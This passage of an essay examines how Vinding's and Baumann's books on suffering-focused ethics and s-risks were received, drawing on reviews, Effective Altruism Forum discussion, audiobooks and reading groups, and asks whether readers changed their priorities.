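That may have been too generous. When critics say that Vinding's view would justify destroying the world, he first answers that many suffering-focused views forbid it, which is true, but his own strict principle does not. He then defends the strict principle too, so he isn't dodging the objection. Still, readers have to keep track of which view each reply defends. This may be what bothered the reviewer, who suspected that the impression came from the eighth chapter, on objections.

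The complaint about authorities was better justified. Another reader pointed out that Vinding cites Parfit's compensation principle, Mill's harm principle and Shiffrin's consent principle without discussing how these philosophers defended them. Vinding replied that Parfit and Shiffrin seem to have treated their principles as starting points needing little or no justification, and that he mentioned Mill's only because it fits a conclusion he had argued for on other grounds. He leaves readers to decide whether such principles are plausible, which he sees as explaining views rather than pushing them.

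Vinding is entitled to leave some premises undefended, since every moral argument has to start somewhere. But learning that Parfit found his own principle obvious does little to help a reader who doesn't. Even a reader who already held a suffering-focused view found the first three chapters rather weak, partly because so much of the evidence consisted of quotations. This reader had a background in empirical science and wasn't used to treating a thinker's opinion as evidence.

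In response to the charge that he conceded too little, Vinding said it would be dishonest to claim he had found a persuasive argument against his view. He asked whether the reviewer knew of a book that defended a moral position in a more explanatory way, and the reviewer didn't name one. The charge is also somewhat unfair, since Vinding admits his principle would in theory justify painlessly ending all life. But the reviewer kept thinking of objections the book listed only briefly or not at all. An author who finds the opposing view unconvincing will struggle to present it at its best, and an academic referee could have helped with this.

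Vinding accepted that he should have explained the chapter on biases more clearly. He said that most of the biases lead people to neglect suffering even by the standards of their own values, so a classical utilitarian could accept nearly the whole list.

### A reviewer who agreed with the conclusions

The reviewer who objected to Vinding by citing love and comradeship wrote a much longer review in 2021, for an online contest that paid $500 for good book reviews. The reviewer already agreed with most of Vinding's views and accepted that the worst sufferers' interests should come first, but didn't find him persuasive. The reviewer thought the descriptions of torture and execution were the most effective passages, but recognised that they work more by shock than by reasoning.

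The reviewer was sympathetic to the book's views but still found its arguments for them weak. People tend to be lenient about arguments for what they already believe, so this verdict deserves more weight than its informal setting suggests. The reviewer also found the first half of the book fairly dry, perhaps because so much of it was familiar. The practical half impressed the reviewer more, especially the case against settling space, which few other writers had made.

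Readers disagreed most about the fifth chapter, where Vinding defends his principle as a moral truth. The contest reviewer thought it was out of place and unconvincing, though unusually interesting. The reader with a background in science thought it might be the most important chapter in the first half. The disagreement is unsurprising, since Vinding says in the chapter that only direct experience can confirm his premises.

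Vinding also commented on the contest review. In December 2021 the reviewer cut many paragraphs about moral realism, after deciding that they partly misrepresented Vinding, and softened some criticisms of his chapter on s-risks. These changes probably made the review fairer, but they also mean the final version is not entirely independent of Vinding.

### The review in a philosophy journal

Rozas reviewed Baumann's book in 2023 in *Eidos*, a philosophy journal published in Colombia. The six-page piece seems to be the only review of either book in an academic journal. Rozas calls the book "groundbreaking" and says he agrees with Baumann most of the time. He has reservations, which he calls "minor points", about the threshold for an s-risk, the use of total suffering and the problem of fanaticism.

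These points are more serious than Rozas suggests. Changing the definition of an s-risk changes what the book is about, and a reader who rejects expected value reasoning loses one of Baumann's main arguments for putting s-risks first. Rozas treats the points as minor because he thinks the practical conclusion holds anyway, even for readers who can't accept fanaticism.

Rozas also has ties to one of Baumann's endorsers, Horta, who teaches at the same university, Santiago de Compostela, and has published with him on suffering-focused ethics. In such a small field, it would be hard to find a knowledgeable reviewer with no connections to the people in it. But a philosopher who thinks that happiness can outweigh torture, or that we can't influence the distant future, would have challenged the book more. No such hostile review of Baumann's, Vinding's or Leighton's book seems to have become well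 known.

### How the forum responded to Baumann

Baumann's announcement received 296 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, where points reflect readers' votes. Vinding's, posted more than two years earlier, received 105. The difference may partly reflect a larger readership by the time of Baumann's post, but Baumann had also written a short book specifically for this audience.

Many commenters congratulated him, and some added examples. Geoffrey Miller mentioned "White Christmas", an episode of the series *Black Mirror*, and Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*. In the novel, a religious society copies the minds of the dead into virtual hells, mostly to frighten the living into behaving well. Kat Woods recommended a one-minute comic about sadistic robots and documentary footage of factory farms.

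Miller wondered why the robots would torture anybody. He found Banks's story more believable, and therefore more frightening, because the torturers had a religious motive. Woods suggested that a programming error might have reversed the robots' goal, or that a dictator might be using them to punish an ethnic group. She thought the most likely s-risks were by-products, as in factory farming, and that the victims would probably be digital minds. But she doubted that anyone could make an emotionally compelling comic about digital minds.

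Their exchange shows why s-risks are hard to publicise accurately. Woods thinks the most likely danger involves indifference, but the stories that move people tend to be about cruelty. Someone who learned about s-risks from the comic might worry about sadistic robots and overlook a company that runs sentient programs because they are cheap. Baumann keeps his examples short to avoid this distortion.

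Nobody in the discussion of Baumann's book disputed that preventing s-risks should be a priority, but most commenters gave no sign of having read the book. Miller commented nine hours after the announcement and didn't know whether Baumann mentioned Banks's novel. Others said the book was on their reading list or they were keen to start the practical part.

The commenters were also already sympathetic to the book's concerns. One asked which chapters to read, saying they didn't need persuading to care about animals, insects or machines. Another recommended most of the book and thought the chapters on politics and long-term impact, and the second half of the chapter on worst-case outcomes, would be especially new to people who knew the basics. Baumann agreed. The lack of dispute is therefore good evidence that the book suited its intended readers, but not that it could convince anyone else.

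### Recordings, reading groups and interviews

When a commenter asked for an audiobook, Baumann said it would take at least several months. A reader, Aaron Bergman, had a computer-voiced version online by 3 November 2022, eight days after the announcement, and soon put it on YouTube and the main podcast apps. In April 2023, Baumann announced a better recording, narrated by Adrian Nelson. Bergman's work suggests more enthusiasm than a vote or a congratulation does, because it took him several days.

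Audio also helped people discover the book. Woods said she had only heard of it because a podcast reads forum posts aloud.

A user who proposed a reading group in London reported two private expressions of interest. On the same forum, tomdug advertised a discussion of *Avoiding the Worst* and linked to the free book and the audiobook, which lasts two hours and 40 minutes. For people without time for either, tomdug suggested the Future of Life Institute's two-part interview with Baumann, which lasts about an hour and a half, or a ten-minute introduction to s-risks. People could join the discussion without having read the book, so attendance at such events would be a poor measure of its readership.

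The Future of Life Institute works on large-scale risks from technology, so its interview could reach listeners who worried about artificial intelligence but had never heard of s-risks. Vinding discussed *Reasoned Politics* on another podcast, Clearer Thinking. The conversation began with hostile politics, disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions. These subjects probably interest more people than extreme suffering does, but that interest isn't evidence that listeners accepted Vinding's moral priorities.

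### How far the books travelled

The available figures suggest a small readership for Vinding's book. Goodreads, where readers keep track of books, listed 90 people as currently reading it and 335 as wanting to. Some of the 90 may have given up long ago. But many people who downloaded a free copy may never have recorded it there, so the number of readers could be much higher.

The animal advocate Matt Ball wrote on his website, in *Two Excerpts* (2023), that Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* "might be the most important philosophy book". He quoted the passage about how much of the worst suffering someone would accept for ten years of bliss, and thought it helped explain why happiness can't offset suffering. The passage doesn't justify that conclusion, because even if suffering had enormous weight, enough happiness could still make up for it.

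A political blogger also reviewed *Reasoned Politics*, and *Book review* describes it as written for a general audience. The blog asks commenters to provide sources, avoid insults and engage with facts and logic, so the blogger was already close to Vinding's ideal of political debate. Vinding's work reached Ball and the blogger beyond the Effective Altruism Forum, but both found in it a more developed version of something they already believed.

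Other forum posts give some idea of what happened to Baumann's book after the first wave of comments. Between December 2022 and August 2023, four substantial posts linked to Baumann's announcement:

| Subject of the post | Date | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting a compassionate form of longtermism | December 2022 | 117 |
| Why our successors may not care about suffering | July 2023 | 74 |
| Whether technological progress favours methods that cause less suffering | August 2023 | 67 |
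| Writings on artificial sentience | August 2023 | 49 |

The posts from July and the start of August 2023 argue against reasons for optimism, a subject Baumann also covers. He hoped for further work of this kind, although a link doesn't show that his book prompted it. Counting links to a single announcement also misses any influence on university courses, translations, academic papers and posts that link directly to the book.

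Vinding's later books are clearer examples of further work. *Compassionate Purpose*, for instance, applies the aim of reducing extreme suffering to habits, relationships and motivation. But these books show his own commitment more than his influence on others.

### Whether anyone changed their priorities

The reviewer of Part I wrote that the book had made it clearer to them that extreme suffering is very bad and hard to outweigh, though they still tended to think that suffering in general can be outweighed. They had worried that people who prioritise suffering would struggle to cooperate with people who want a larger, happier population, but were now more hopeful. In a later comment, they still gave some weight to humanity's flourishing, even if reaching it required extreme suffering. Vinding replied that he saw little engagement with his arguments against such trades.

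The reader with a background in science, who already held a suffering-focused view, said Vinding's book had strengthened their conviction that reducing suffering should be a foremost priority and had given them new ideas about how to do it. They added that they had yet to see how they would act on this.

Woods gave the most striking account of coming to care about s-risks, but she credited the one-minute comic with making her grasp their importance. She was also not surprised that people move from animal welfare to s-risks, because factory farming shows how suffering can become widespread without malevolent people. If she is right, experience of animal advocacy may bring more people into the field than books do, and Baumann's book may be more useful to them once they are interested.

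One reader told Vinding that thinking deeply about suffering was often very depressing, and asked how to make it feel less dark than working towards a distant utopia. Vinding recommended cultivating compassion, the wish for others to be free from suffering, more than empathy in the sense of sharing their pain. Another commenter thought suffering-focused views were at a disadvantage because their greatest possible success is the absence of something, which makes it hard to tell a heroic story about them. One listener found the narration of Baumann's audiobook so pleasant that he might recommend it over the text to people who find s-risks distressing.

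None of these readers reported changing jobs or donating to different causes because of the books. Some may have done so later without mentioning it, and people who comment on a forum are not typical readers. Soon after Baumann's announcement, the group High Impact Professionals pointed out in the comments that the Center for Reducing Suffering was looking for a communications director, which gave interested readers one way to act.
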